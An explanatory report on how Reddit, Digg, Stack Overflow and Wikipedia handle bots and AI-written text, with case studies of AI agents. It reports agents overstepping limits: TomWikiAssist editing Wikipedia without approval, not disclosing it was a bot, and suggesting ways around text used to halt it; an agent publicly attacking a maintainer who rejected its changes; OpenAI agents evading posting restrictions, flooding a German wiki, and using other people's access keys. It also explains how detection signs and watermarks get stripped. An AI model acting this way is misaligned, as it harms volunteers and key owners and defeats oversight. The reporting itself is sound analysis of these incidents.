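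The team removes every public accusation, but Gilbert admits that it has itself banned real people it took for bots. Although members can appeal, some have left because the accusation upset them. Gilbert's account is one moderator's experience and gives no error rate. Still, it shows a harm that figures on removed accounts leave out, because the totals don't distinguish a wrongly banned expert who gives up from a bot.

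Reddit wants to make it easier to report suspected bots, and it plans to treat comments that call out an account as a signal for its systems. This conflicts with the practice of r/AskHistorians, which deletes such comments. Private reports would work better, because they would give Reddit the signal without exposing the accused member to a public accusation.

### Digg's two months

Digg, a site where people share links and vote on them, was once a rival of Reddit. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought back the brand in 2025, and a new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). It closed two months later.

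Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, mainly blamed bots for the failure of the site's relaunch. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), he said that spammers noticed within hours that links on Digg still improved a site's ranking in Google's results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside services, but this was not enough. Mezzell said that a site that cannot trust its votes and comments has lost its foundation.

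Bots were only one of the reasons Digg went offline. Digg also admitted that it had underestimated how loyal people were to existing sites, according to disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026), and the Daily Dot quotes the company as saying it had not found the right "product-market fit". A company that is laying off staff has some reason to stress a cause outside its control, such as bots, and Digg did not publish the share of its accounts that were automated.

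The explanation is still plausible, because a new site lacks most of the evidence that an old one uses. A ten-year-old Reddit account with thousands of varied comments is unlikely to be a throwaway bot, but Digg had no long account histories to check because everybody was new. It also had few established members to notice strange behaviour or outvote it.

To compare Digg with the hypothetical site above, suppose that half of that site's 1,000,000 accounts were bots and the test was equally accurate. It would flag 450,000 bots and only 5,000 people, so almost every flag would be correct. But it would also miss 50,000 bots, or one for every ten people, which might be enough to decide many votes. A site under attack can therefore be overrun even if nearly all its bans are correct, whereas the main concern for a quiet subreddit is accusing innocent people.

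Readers commenting on Slashdot suggested making accounts harder to get. Some favoured a small fee, like the $10 that the forum Something Awful charges. Others pointed to Lobsters, a technology site where new members need an invitation and the site records who invited them. Established members have a reason to be careful about whom they invite, because a disruptive guest reflects badly on the person who invited them. Both methods also keep out some honest newcomers, especially those who have no money to spare or know nobody on the site.

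### Objections to human checks

After Huffman first mentioned the idea of checks on a podcast on 21 March 2026, some Reddit users said they would leave if the checks threatened their anonymity. People use Reddit to discuss illnesses, debts and abusive partners because nobody there knows their names. According to CyberInsider, Huffman replied that transparency and privacy can coexist and that there would be no sitewide verification. He promised that Reddit would not learn the person's identity and that the checking company would not learn which Reddit account was theirs, which answers much of the objection. But this protection depends on both companies keeping to the arrangement, and governments can demand more intrusive checks than Reddit would choose.

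Theft is a further worry with biometric schemes, because people can replace a stolen password but not their irises. Checks on the user's own device largely avoid this problem, since the site needs only the result. But a scheme that proves each user is a different person has to compare people with one another, so it must store something derived from their bodies, however well protected. World's launches have caused controversy in various countries. A site that only needs to check that somebody is present has little reason to ask for an iris scan.

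Checks can also shut people out. Someone who reads Reddit on a library computer may have no device that supports a passkey, and others cannot or will not have their face or eyes scanned. Reddit says that few accounts will face a check and that it is exploring several methods. Having several methods helps only if a person who cannot use one is offered another. If members' suspicions help to trigger checks, the English learners and disabled people whom Gilbert describes could also be checked more often than other users.

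Some users feared that opponents would report them as bots to silence unpopular views. Huffman's post did not set out specific safeguards against this. A site could check reported accounts but never restrict them because of reports alone, and it could give less weight to reports from accounts that have often been wrong.

Others worried about what happens after a mistake. One user said she lost her Instagram account after the company wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent videos of herself but did not get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Reddit could reduce this risk by having a person review failed checks and, in the meantime, letting the account keep posting in subreddits whose moderators vouch for it.

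## Rules against machine-written text

Communities that regulate posts do not need to find out who is behind an account. A ban on machine-written answers applies equally to an AI agent, a spammer and a student who pastes from a chatbot. Stack Overflow adopted such a ban within a week of ChatGPT's release in 2022. English Wikipedia did not bar machine-written text from both new and existing articles until March 2026.

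### Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people soon began pasting its answers into Stack Overflow. By 6 December the site had temporarily banned these answers. According to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot* (2022), it did so because too few of them were correct.

Stack Overflow members had always voted down wrong answers, but ChatGPT's were harder to deal with because they looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. If one user pastes an answer every two minutes, and someone who knows the subject needs ten minutes to test each one, an hour of pasting creates five hours of checking. In the meantime, the wrong answers can attract upvotes and earn the user reputation.

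The ban never extended beyond Stack Overflow to the rest of its network, according to a contributor to *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a thread on the Python programming language's forum. Each site discussed the question separately. Members of the Unix and Linux site, for example, also decided that they did not want AI-generated answers.

*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow after the ban with the subreddit r/AskProgramming. Answers on Stack Overflow were longer, more positive and more complex in their language than those on the subreddit, and received more upvotes than before. The questions did not noticeably change. However, people posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

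The drop in activity is hard to attribute to the ban, because ChatGPT had appeared less than a week earlier and many programmers began asking it their questions. A comparison with another programming forum helps only if ChatGPT drew people away from both at the same rate. The study also used Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT as a second natural experiment, which makes the results on answers more convincing. Even so, upvotes measure what readers liked, which had included some of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

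### The moderators' strike of 2023

Moderators enforced the ban by deleting answers and suspending the people who posted them. In a post on 30 May 2023, the company told them to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for AI-written posts. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that the company justified the instruction by calling moderators' intuition inadequate and detection software demonstrably inaccurate. The company also said its own analyses strongly indicated that moderators were misidentifying AI text across the network and that the potential for false positives was very high.

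On 5 June, moderators and other contributors across the network announced a strike. In an open letter, they said the new instructions almost completely prohibited moderating AI-generated content and would let incorrect information and plagiarism spread. The strikers also objected to the company's restrictions on API access and on public copies of the sites' data.

In the dispute over wrongful suspensions, one reply to the company was that Stack Overflow's moderators had not used detection software as their main evidence, and that most or all had not used it at all. This answered the company's criticism of detectors but not its criticism of the moderators' intuition. Someone could have tested that intuition by giving the moderators a mixture of answers known to come from people and from ChatGPT, and counting their mistakes. Neither side appears to have published such a test, so the rate of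 wrongful suspensions remains unknown.

Some people joined the strike mainly because of how the company had made the decision. In *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, jlericson (2023) thought the company's large bet on AI was misguided but called it only the backdrop. About three and a half years earlier, moderators had complained that they suddenly had to enforce rules nobody had consulted them about. To prevent mass resignations, the company agreed to a series of changes. jlericson thought the 2023 instructions broke the spirit of that agreement, if not the letter.

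This objection matters for any rule on machine-written text, because all such rules depend on tedious, unpaid work. A company can change its policy in a day, but it cannot easily replace volunteers who know enough about databases or Linux to recognise an answer that is plausible but wrong.

Negotiators reached a settlement in early August 2023. Interim rules that moderators had helped write replaced the May instructions, and moderators could again act against AI-written posts. Each site still decides its own policy, and Stack Overflow still has its ban. However, the company's Answer Bot also posts machine-written text, so the difference between how the company treats the bot and how it treats members who paste from a chatbot depends on how thoroughly people review the bot's answers.

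### Speedy deletion on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss an article for seven days before deleting it, but a chatbot can write one in a minute. In August 2025, English Wikipedia let administrators delete some machine-written pages without this discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the argument for the change, that Wikipedia has a problem if people can generate bogus content faster than the site can delete it.

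The criterion, G15, covers pages that nobody seems to have reviewed before posting. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes one kind of evidence, wording that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". Anyone who had read the article before posting it would probably have removed that wording.

*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up, reports that by October 2026 the criterion also listed unusual technical markup and sources that do not exist or make no sense. Administrators must rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link, and one faulty citation is not enough evidence on its own. A high score from detection software is not a valid ground for speedy deletion. The page's creator can object through a button on the page, or ask for a review if an administrator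 has already deleted it.

G15 works well because it requires evidence that other people can check. An administrator can confirm in a minute that a book does not exist, without judging the author's style. But careless people leave most of this evidence. An AI agent's software can remove a chatbot's greeting before saving the page and check that each source exists, so a moderately careful operator would rarely lose an article under this rule.

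### The March 2026 guideline

G15 did not cover a paragraph added to an existing article, or a new article from which the signs of machine writing had been removed. An earlier guideline barred editors from generating new articles from scratch, but Adair reports that many editors saw it as a placeholder. The March 2026 guideline, prompted partly by the AI agent TomWikiAssist's edits, bars the use of language models to generate or rewrite any article content. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models explains that such text often violates several of the site's core content policies.

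Wikipedia editors approved the rule on 20 March. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Either count fits Adair's description of overwhelming support in a discussion of more than 40 editors. That is a small group to set a rule for everyone who edits the site, although any editor could have joined the discussion.

The guideline has two exceptions:

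- **Refining one's own writing.** Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to text they wrote, and may use some of its suggestions after checking them. The model must not add content of its own.
- **Translation.** Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance. According to Quartz, they must know the original language well enough to check the result.

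Both exceptions depend on a person checking text that already reads well. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that models can go beyond what an editor asks and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. For example, an editor might write that a flood "may have weakened" a bridge and cite a report that says the same. If a model shortens this to "weakened", the sentence reads more smoothly, but the report no longer supports it.

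The translation exception has already caused trouble. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors investigated OKA, an organisation that pays people to translate articles. They found that it relied mostly on low-paid contractors in the Global South, who had instructions to paste articles into popular chatbots. A shared spreadsheet also told the contractors to have Gemini or ChatGPT suggest more readable versions of an article's opening section, and not to change the content unless they had checked the output. These instructions are quite similar to Wikipedia's own conditions, yet invented claims still got into articles. Telling translators to check the output is not enough if they have many articles to finish and little time for each.

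### How editors recognise machine-written text

Wikipedia editors share an advice page that lists phrases and formatting typical of AI writing. The page has no official force, and it acknowledges that many of the same features occur in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. Models learned to write from human text, so some people's writing inevitably shares these features.

Style is therefore useful mainly for finding passages to check more closely. Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline and co-founded the volunteer project that cleans up AI text, described the work in an October 2026 interview that 林 summarises. Besides looking for stock phrases, volunteers now examine an account's editing history and check whether citations support the claims attached to them. Often a source is real but the article misdescribes it. An article about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French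 publications that were off the subject, and the French one was about a different organism.

The project's guide suggests finding out who added a doubtful passage, then checking that editor's other recent additions and the first versions of articles they created. It advises talking to the editor before taking the matter further. If the clean-up is too big for one person, editors can take it to a public noticeboard for AI problems.

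Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) supports this focus on citations. The organisation helps university classes edit Wikipedia, and its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that whenever the detector Pangram flagged a student's text, he found a claim in it that did not match its source. But he checked only flagged work, so his experience does not show how often unflagged student writing has the same fault.

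Detectors have improved since the company dismissed them in 2023. Before adopting Pangram, Wiki Education ran it on years of past student work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release. This is a sensible test, because any hit on work that old would almost certainly have been wrong. It doesn't measure how much AI text the detector misses, and students at American universities are not typical of Wikipedia editors. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, or about 6%.

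*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) found a similar share by applying two older detectors to new articles. The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged over 5% of new English articles. If 50 of every 1,000 new articles are flagged, about ten of those, or one in five, are probably human work. The detectors can therefore help estimate how common AI text is, but they are too inaccurate to justify punishing anyone.

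Under the March guideline, editors need more than stylistic or linguistic signs before they impose sanctions. They should also consider the person's recent edits and whether the text complies with the core content policies.

| Evidence | What it can justify | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's reply left in the page | Speedy deletion | Easy to remove before posting |
| Several sources that do not exist | Speedy deletion | An agent can check that its sources exist |
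| Real sources that do not support the text | Removing the claim, whoever wrote it | Slow to check |
| A high detector score | A closer look | Some false alarms and an unknown number of misses |
| Typical phrases and formatting | A closer look | Some people write this way |

### Warnings and watermarks

Software can also catch machine-written text as it is being added. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has shown a warning when someone pastes a long enough passage that carries hidden data from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek, according to 林. The user can remove the passage or keep it and give a reason.

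The developers expected the warning to miss some pastes because chatbot companies keep changing the hidden data, but they explain in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check* that a moment's pause for newcomers and a hint for experienced editors would still be worthwhile. One tester found that the warning did not appear for text pasted from a phone's clipboard or copied with some chatbots' "copy" buttons. An AI agent that edits through the API would not see the warning because it never uses the visual editor.

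OpenAI's watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text that a detector can test for. Rijo (2026) reports the company's results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector was set to wrongly flag about 1% of passages. In writing about psychology, it found the watermark in about 80% of passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those of roughly 300. It did much worse on mathematics, where the writer has less freedom in choosing words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

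OpenAI is adding a watermark to eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machines. Customers who use its models through the API have to switch the watermark on themselves, and an operator who wants an agent to pass as human has no reason to do so. Wikipedia's volunteers cannot routinely check suspicious paragraphs for the watermark, because OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

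Even a perfect watermark would not show whether an edit broke Wikipedia's guideline. The mark could appear both in a paragraph that a model invented and in one that an editor wrote, had a model polish, and then checked.

### Is it quicker to find the author or the error?

Wikipedia already forbids unsupported claims, and the practical advantage of also banning machine-written text is that it can save editors time. If an editor can show that a model wrote ten paragraphs, the editor can remove all ten without comparing each with its sources. This saves time only when the evidence of AI use is quicker to find than the errors, as when a chatbot's greeting is still in the text. When the text has no such signs, editors have to check the citations anyway, and an unsupported claim is then enough to justify removal under the older rule.

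Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors act once a discussion has established that someone has a history of using AI. They may undo that person's similar contributions from the same period without reviewing each one. They can also nominate articles that the person wrote alone for deletion, and an administrator may remove them if nobody objects within five days. The process is meant for accounts that are blocked or mostly inactive, and editors must wait until a blocked person has had time to appeal.

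Anyone can restore the removed text, but must first review it and its sources and take responsibility for it. Someone who wants to keep 200 machine-written paragraphs therefore has to check them, a job that usually falls to the volunteers who want them gone. Some good paragraphs will be lost because nobody has time to check them, but that seems acceptable when most of an account's work is unreliable.

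Presumptive removal also means that Wikipedia is judging accounts again, because it relies on one account's pattern of edits. It works best against a single account that has added hundreds of passages. If an operator spreads the same passages over 50 accounts, editors must either establish a history of AI use for each account or prove that the same operator runs them all.

### Honest writers who use AI

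Like a ban on AI agents, a ban on AI text gives honest people a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Editors will check a paragraph if its edit summary credits ChatGPT, but may never question the same paragraph without that credit. Stack Exchange sites that allow AI text with a credit give people less reason to hide it, although these sites also have to check more of it.

A commenter on English Wikipedia's paste warning said that people who are not confident in English account for a decent amount of the site's AI use, and suggested that the warning could direct them to a Wikipedia in their own language. That would help someone who wants to write about their home town, whose neighbours may read that edition, but not a Vietnamese engineer who has found an error in the English article on suspension bridges. The exception for refining one's own writing allows the engineer to write an awkward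 sentence and have a model correct it, as long as the engineer can tell whether the correction changed the meaning.

The rule against sanctions based on style protects these writers from the worst mistakes, but it doesn't stop an editor from removing a paragraph that merely sounds like AI. A newcomer may not know how to object to the removal and may leave.

### Whether better models would change the rule

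Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia and sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, opposes letting AI edit articles directly because it makes errors and people cannot really trust it. In June 2026 he said that newer models make things up less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He saw a use for agents that alert editors to news on obscure subjects they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, 2026, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*). An editor would then read the news and decide what to write, so a false alert would waste a few minutes without adding an error to the article.

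Wales does not set English Wikipedia's content rules, but the guideline gives much the same reason. If errors are the only objection, editors should relax the ban once a model can reliably match claims to sources. They could test this with the kind of trial they already require of bots.

A second reason for the ban would remain even if models improved. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), reporting on Lebleu's October interview, describes the ban's aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". On this view, even an accurate machine-written article does not belong. Readers can get a chatbot's account of a subject from a chatbot, and an encyclopedia that people wrote independently gives them something to compare it with. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to enforce. Editors can open a source to show that it doesn't support a claim,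 but they have no comparable way to show that a machine wrote an accurate, well-cited paragraph in an ordinary style.

### Agents that write little or nothing

An AI agent can affect a community without writing any articles or answers. On Stack Exchange, it could vote for one company's products through an account with enough reputation. On Wikipedia, it could add warning notices to articles, move them between categories, or undo other people's edits. The March guideline does not apply to these edits because they don't involve generating article text, but the bot policy does, including its rule on bot-like editing if the agent works fast or on a large scale.

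English Wikipedia also restricts the use of generative AI in discussions, as Wiki Education notes, so editors have some grounds to object if an agent argues at length about a deletion. The restriction is harder to apply to a three-word message, which contains almost nothing editors can examine for signs of AI use.

Rules against machine-written text also don't limit how much agents read. Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales also asked AI companies to "pay their fair share" of the server costs.

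## What happened when AI agents joined without permission

Most bot rules assume somebody wants a bot to take part in a community and has thought about what it should do there. In 2026, some operators sent AI agents to communities without asking anyone there. Other agents joined websites without being told to, because the sites were useful for their work elsewhere. English Wikipedia's editors spent much of March dealing with TomWikiAssist, an agent that its operator had sent.

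### TomWikiAssist's articles

TomWikiAssist was the Wikipedia account of tom-assistant, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model. On its blog, *Tom's Notes*, the agent says its everyday work is helping someone called Bryan with tasks, research and scheduling. Bryan Jacobs is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), Jacobs said that important things were missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job adding them.

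The agent wrote new articles on Long Bets (a site for public wagers about the distant future), Constitutional AI (a way of training a model to follow written principles), and scalable oversight (research into how people can supervise very capable AI systems). The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors later replaced the article with a redirect to another page. Volunteers accepted some of the agent's other changes at first, according to IBTimes UK.

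Accounts differ on when the agent started editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK both date its first edits to the first week of March, but the agent wrote, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it. An editor flagged it on about 6 March, so by its own account it would have started in February.

The agent and The Wikipedian also disagree about how much the agent edited. The agent wrote that it had been editing "at scale", whereas The Wikipedian describes a human pace and volume. Neither gives a number of edits. Both descriptions could be fair, because a few new articles in a week amount to few edits but a lot of text for volunteers to check.

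### The warning and the block

SecretSpectre, the editor who flagged the account, left a standard first-level warning that its writing looked like a chatbot's and might contain invented citations. TomWikiAssist replied that it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page saying so. The Wikipedian credits it with volunteering this, but the notice appeared only after the warning. In *Being Flagged*, tom-assistant (2026) conceded that it should have disclosed this at the start, so that reviewers could decide how closely to check its work.

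In the notice, the agent also took responsibility for the accuracy of everything it added. This promise meant little because an agent loses nothing by breaking it. Wikipedia's bot policy calls for the name of the operator's own Wikipedia account, which is more useful than such a promise.

The agent admitted that it had not applied for bot approval. Malwarebytes reports that the agent later blamed the slow process, and some requests do stay open for more than a year. IBTimes UK reports that the agent had settled on a plausible reading of the rules that let it continue. A later blog post attributed this to motivated reasoning. None of these accounts is good evidence of why the agent went ahead, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that had no part in its original choice.

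According to The Wikipedian, an editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude and stop the agent. The agent stopped posting. The administrator Chaotic Enby blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot.

Blocked users can normally still write on their own discussion page. Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked there what the agent was for, in case it was still running. The agent answered at length the next day and named its alleged operator, although nobody had asked for a full name. *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026) reports that Chaotic Enby also asked whether Bryan had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to on its own. The agent replied that he had set only a general direction.

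An editor tried the character string again, and the agent kept replying. Sources disagree about whether the string had ever worked. The Wikipedian reports that it worked once and then failed. It adds that the editor who posted the string found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. According to the agent's blog post, both attempts came after the block and neither affected it. Gizmodo also reports that the attempt failed.

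The Wikipedian's account is the most detailed, and a change to the code would explain the two results. But the agent may have gone quiet the first time for another reason, such as its operator stopping the program. The block kept the account from editing articles however the model reacted, and whether or not the agent was still running.

### The complaint against the editors

TomWikiAssist next used its discussion page to complain about the editors' conduct. It accused one of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot, and described the attempt to halt it as harassment. It also argued that requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from posting the complaint on the noticeboard where editors report one another's behaviour, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider doing so for it.

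An administrator then removed its access to the discussion page, which left the account unable to post anywhere on English Wikipedia.

The part about its operator has some merit, because Wikipedia's harassment policy protects him like anyone else. By the agent's account, one editor asked it to identify Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then sent an email asking, "Is this Bryan?" But the agent had published a full name, and editors could not tell whether it was the right one. They could have asked for a reply from the operator's own Wikipedia account, which is all the bot policy requires, without looking for him on other sites.

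Editors could also have enforced the rule against answering through the bot's account and waited for a person to reply. Instead, these volunteers read and answered long messages from a program that could produce another in seconds.

### The blog posts and the operator's account

The agent kept posting on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *The Interrogation*, a blog post dated 12 March, it called the block fair but objected that editors had asked about the agent itself and hardly mentioned its edits. The Wikipedian notes that the post left out the agent's own complaint against the editors. According to Malwarebytes, the agent also described on Moltbook the attempt to halt it with text and suggested ways to get around such text.

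The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, was involved in the posts, which news reports presented as an AI's furious response to a ban. According to *tom blog*, tom-assistant's page on how the blog works, each draft waits 24 to 48 hours and Jacobs then reviews it before publication. Jacobs also told his interviewer that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its experience. The posts help establish what happened where other sources agree with them, but they are poor evidence that the agent decided on its own to protest.

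Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the attempt to halt the agent and the efforts to find out who ran it. According to the agent, he learned about its edits when the editors did. If the blog's instructions were followed, he reviewed posts on a personal blog but not articles in an encyclopedia.

### Whether to judge the edits or the editor

The agent mainly argued that editors should have examined its work. It said it checked the details of research papers against online databases and compared its claims with the sources it cited. It got years wrong, misnamed fields in citations and made questionable decisions about which subjects deserved an article, but it did not invent sources. When an editor pointed out citation errors in the article on Constitutional AI, the agent corrected them the same day. It complained that SecretSpectre had recognised a pattern in the writing without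 checking any citations, though it accepted that this was a reasonable way to handle a large volume of edits.

Wikipedia has some precedent for this view, since it accepts pseudonymous editors and judged ClueBot NG partly by its error rate. Readers don't benefit when Wikipedia deletes an accurate article that its citations support.

The argument for judging the editor is about edits nobody has checked yet. Somebody must be able to change the agent's instructions, repair its mistakes and turn it off. The agent's reports of its own checks don't replace that person, especially as they come from the same program that made the edits.

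The editors who wanted a block had the better case, because English Wikipedia already barred language models from writing new articles from scratch and required approval for bots. An administrator could therefore block the agent without judging the quality of its articles. If the operator had applied for approval, a trial should have examined the agent's citations.

Some editors questioned whether TomWikiAssist was a real agent. One editor replied that this didn't affect how they should proceed, because Wikipedia would treat a person pretending to be an agent the same way. This reasoning holds for the block, but whether the agent was real matters more for what other communities should learn from the case. If a person wrote some of the replies, the agent would seem more capable than it was.

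TomWikiAssist plainly broke these parts of the bot policy:

- It edited articles without approval.
- Its user page did not identify its operator's Wikipedia account.
- It answered complaints through the bot's account.

The agent did not appear to break the rules on speed or server load, and nobody reported that it had repeated one faulty edit across many pages. Editors caught it because volunteers look at every new article and recognised the style. An agent that added single paragraphs to old articles might have gone unnoticed for longer.

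Editors had been expecting something like this. In mid-February they had begun discussing what protection the site had against AI agents. By the time The Wikipedian described the discussion, it had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people. One participant thought AI was already destroying the project, while others were much calmer. The stricter guideline on machine-written text followed on 20 March.

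### HermeneuticMind

The day before that vote, editors reported a second suspected agent at the administrators' noticeboard. The account, HermeneuticMind, was making machine-written edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses, which make blocking by network address much less effective. It did not disclose that it was automated or argue with anyone. According to The Wikipedian, it stopped, and an administrator blocked it.

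The account never answered, so the evidence that it was an AI agent is weaker than for TomWikiAssist. A person pasting text from a chatbot could have left much the same record. Editors did not need to know which it was, because ignoring warnings while adding unsuitable text is a reason to block anyone.

The comparison gives operators another reason to keep quiet. Both accounts were blocked, but TomWikiAssist's late disclosure also led to days of questions and to newspaper articles naming Jacobs. The Wikipedian reports no consequence for whoever ran HermeneuticMind beyond the loss of the account.

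### An attack on a software maintainer

A month before TomWikiAssist's ban, an agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its changes to an open-source project he maintained. Malwarebytes reports that the agent later apologised.

Shambaugh could reject the changes, so in that sense the project's admission rule worked, but it could not protect him from what the agent published elsewhere. A Wikipedia administrator who blocks an agent has no such protection either, and a volunteer who expects a public attack may hesitate to refuse the next agent. The waiting period for tom-assistant's blog was meant as a precaution against such attacks, though it helps only if somebody reads the draft and is willing to stop it. The page describing the waiting period refers to what appears to be the same incident.

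### DseWiki becomes a message board

The operators of these agents had chosen, or appeared to have chosen, to involve them in a project. OpenAI's agents, however, had no instruction to take part in DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that people can edit much like Wikipedia. According to tbreak, the agents were not supposed to write anything on the public internet.

The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks, and they used the wiki's pages to leave one another answers. They also got around restrictions meant to prevent them from posting. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives these dates from an investigation by a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective:

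- 11 May: agents try test edits on another wiki.
- 24 May: agents begin posting collections of links on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices the spam and removes it.
- 16 June: activity rises sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents make backup copies of pages as a moderator deletes the originals.
- 22 June: the activity stops.
- 1–2 July: a last burst of edits appears, on another subject.

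Reports give different but compatible totals for the edits. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* says the researchers found roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki, out of about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined.

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone would be weak evidence, since anyone can choose them. The researchers also found that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, and they identified related traffic from a service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. Many companies rent Microsoft's servers, so the addresses narrowed the possibilities but did not prove who ran the agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the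 agents were its own.

Those account names were also a poor form of disclosure. They suggested a company but gave no indication that the accounts were automated, what they were doing, or whom to contact. A moderator could reasonably have taken "OpenAIResearcher" for a joke or a person's account.

A speed limit would have done little. Spread evenly over a week, 13,000 edits is about 1.3 a minute, far below the 20 a minute that English Wikipedia's norm allows a single bot. At that maximum rate, one bot could have made them all in under 11 hours. But a person spending 30 seconds on each edit would need about 108 hours to check them, and a dormant wiki may not have anyone with the time.

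The moderators mainly deleted pages, but the agents could still write new messages, and they told one another about the deletions and where to find backups. Blocking individual accounts would probably have worked badly too, since the edits came from many accounts. The moderators could have made the whole wiki read-only for a while. This would stop everybody's work on an active site, but few people would have noticed on DseWiki.

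Nolan reports that the activity ended abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. This is plausible given the timing, but the edits in early July suggest that any shutdown was incomplete or that other agents knew about the wiki.

### OpenAI's response

The public learned about DseWiki on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the main activity stopped. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that some people at the company had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

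OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It later confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" and acknowledged that agents had written to several websites. NDTV reports that the company treated this as misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow people's intentions, and not as a security breach that called for urgent disclosure. The company also said standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue and promised a framework within weeks.

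DseWiki's moderators had to clean up the same pages whether or not "hacking" is the right word for what happened. A policy like Wikipedia's would have made OpenAI responsible for the cleanup.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst ones. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator before it told the public. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode.

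Other people soon found more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd account names and repeated phrases. He and other volunteers on a Discord server traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could not link most of the new sites to a particular company.

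*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. A teacher has even less chance than Wikipedia of tracing such edits to an operator. The article also reports that agents used other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI service. If the service had limited or revoked one of those keys, it would have punished the key's owner, who had been careless but had not sent an agent.

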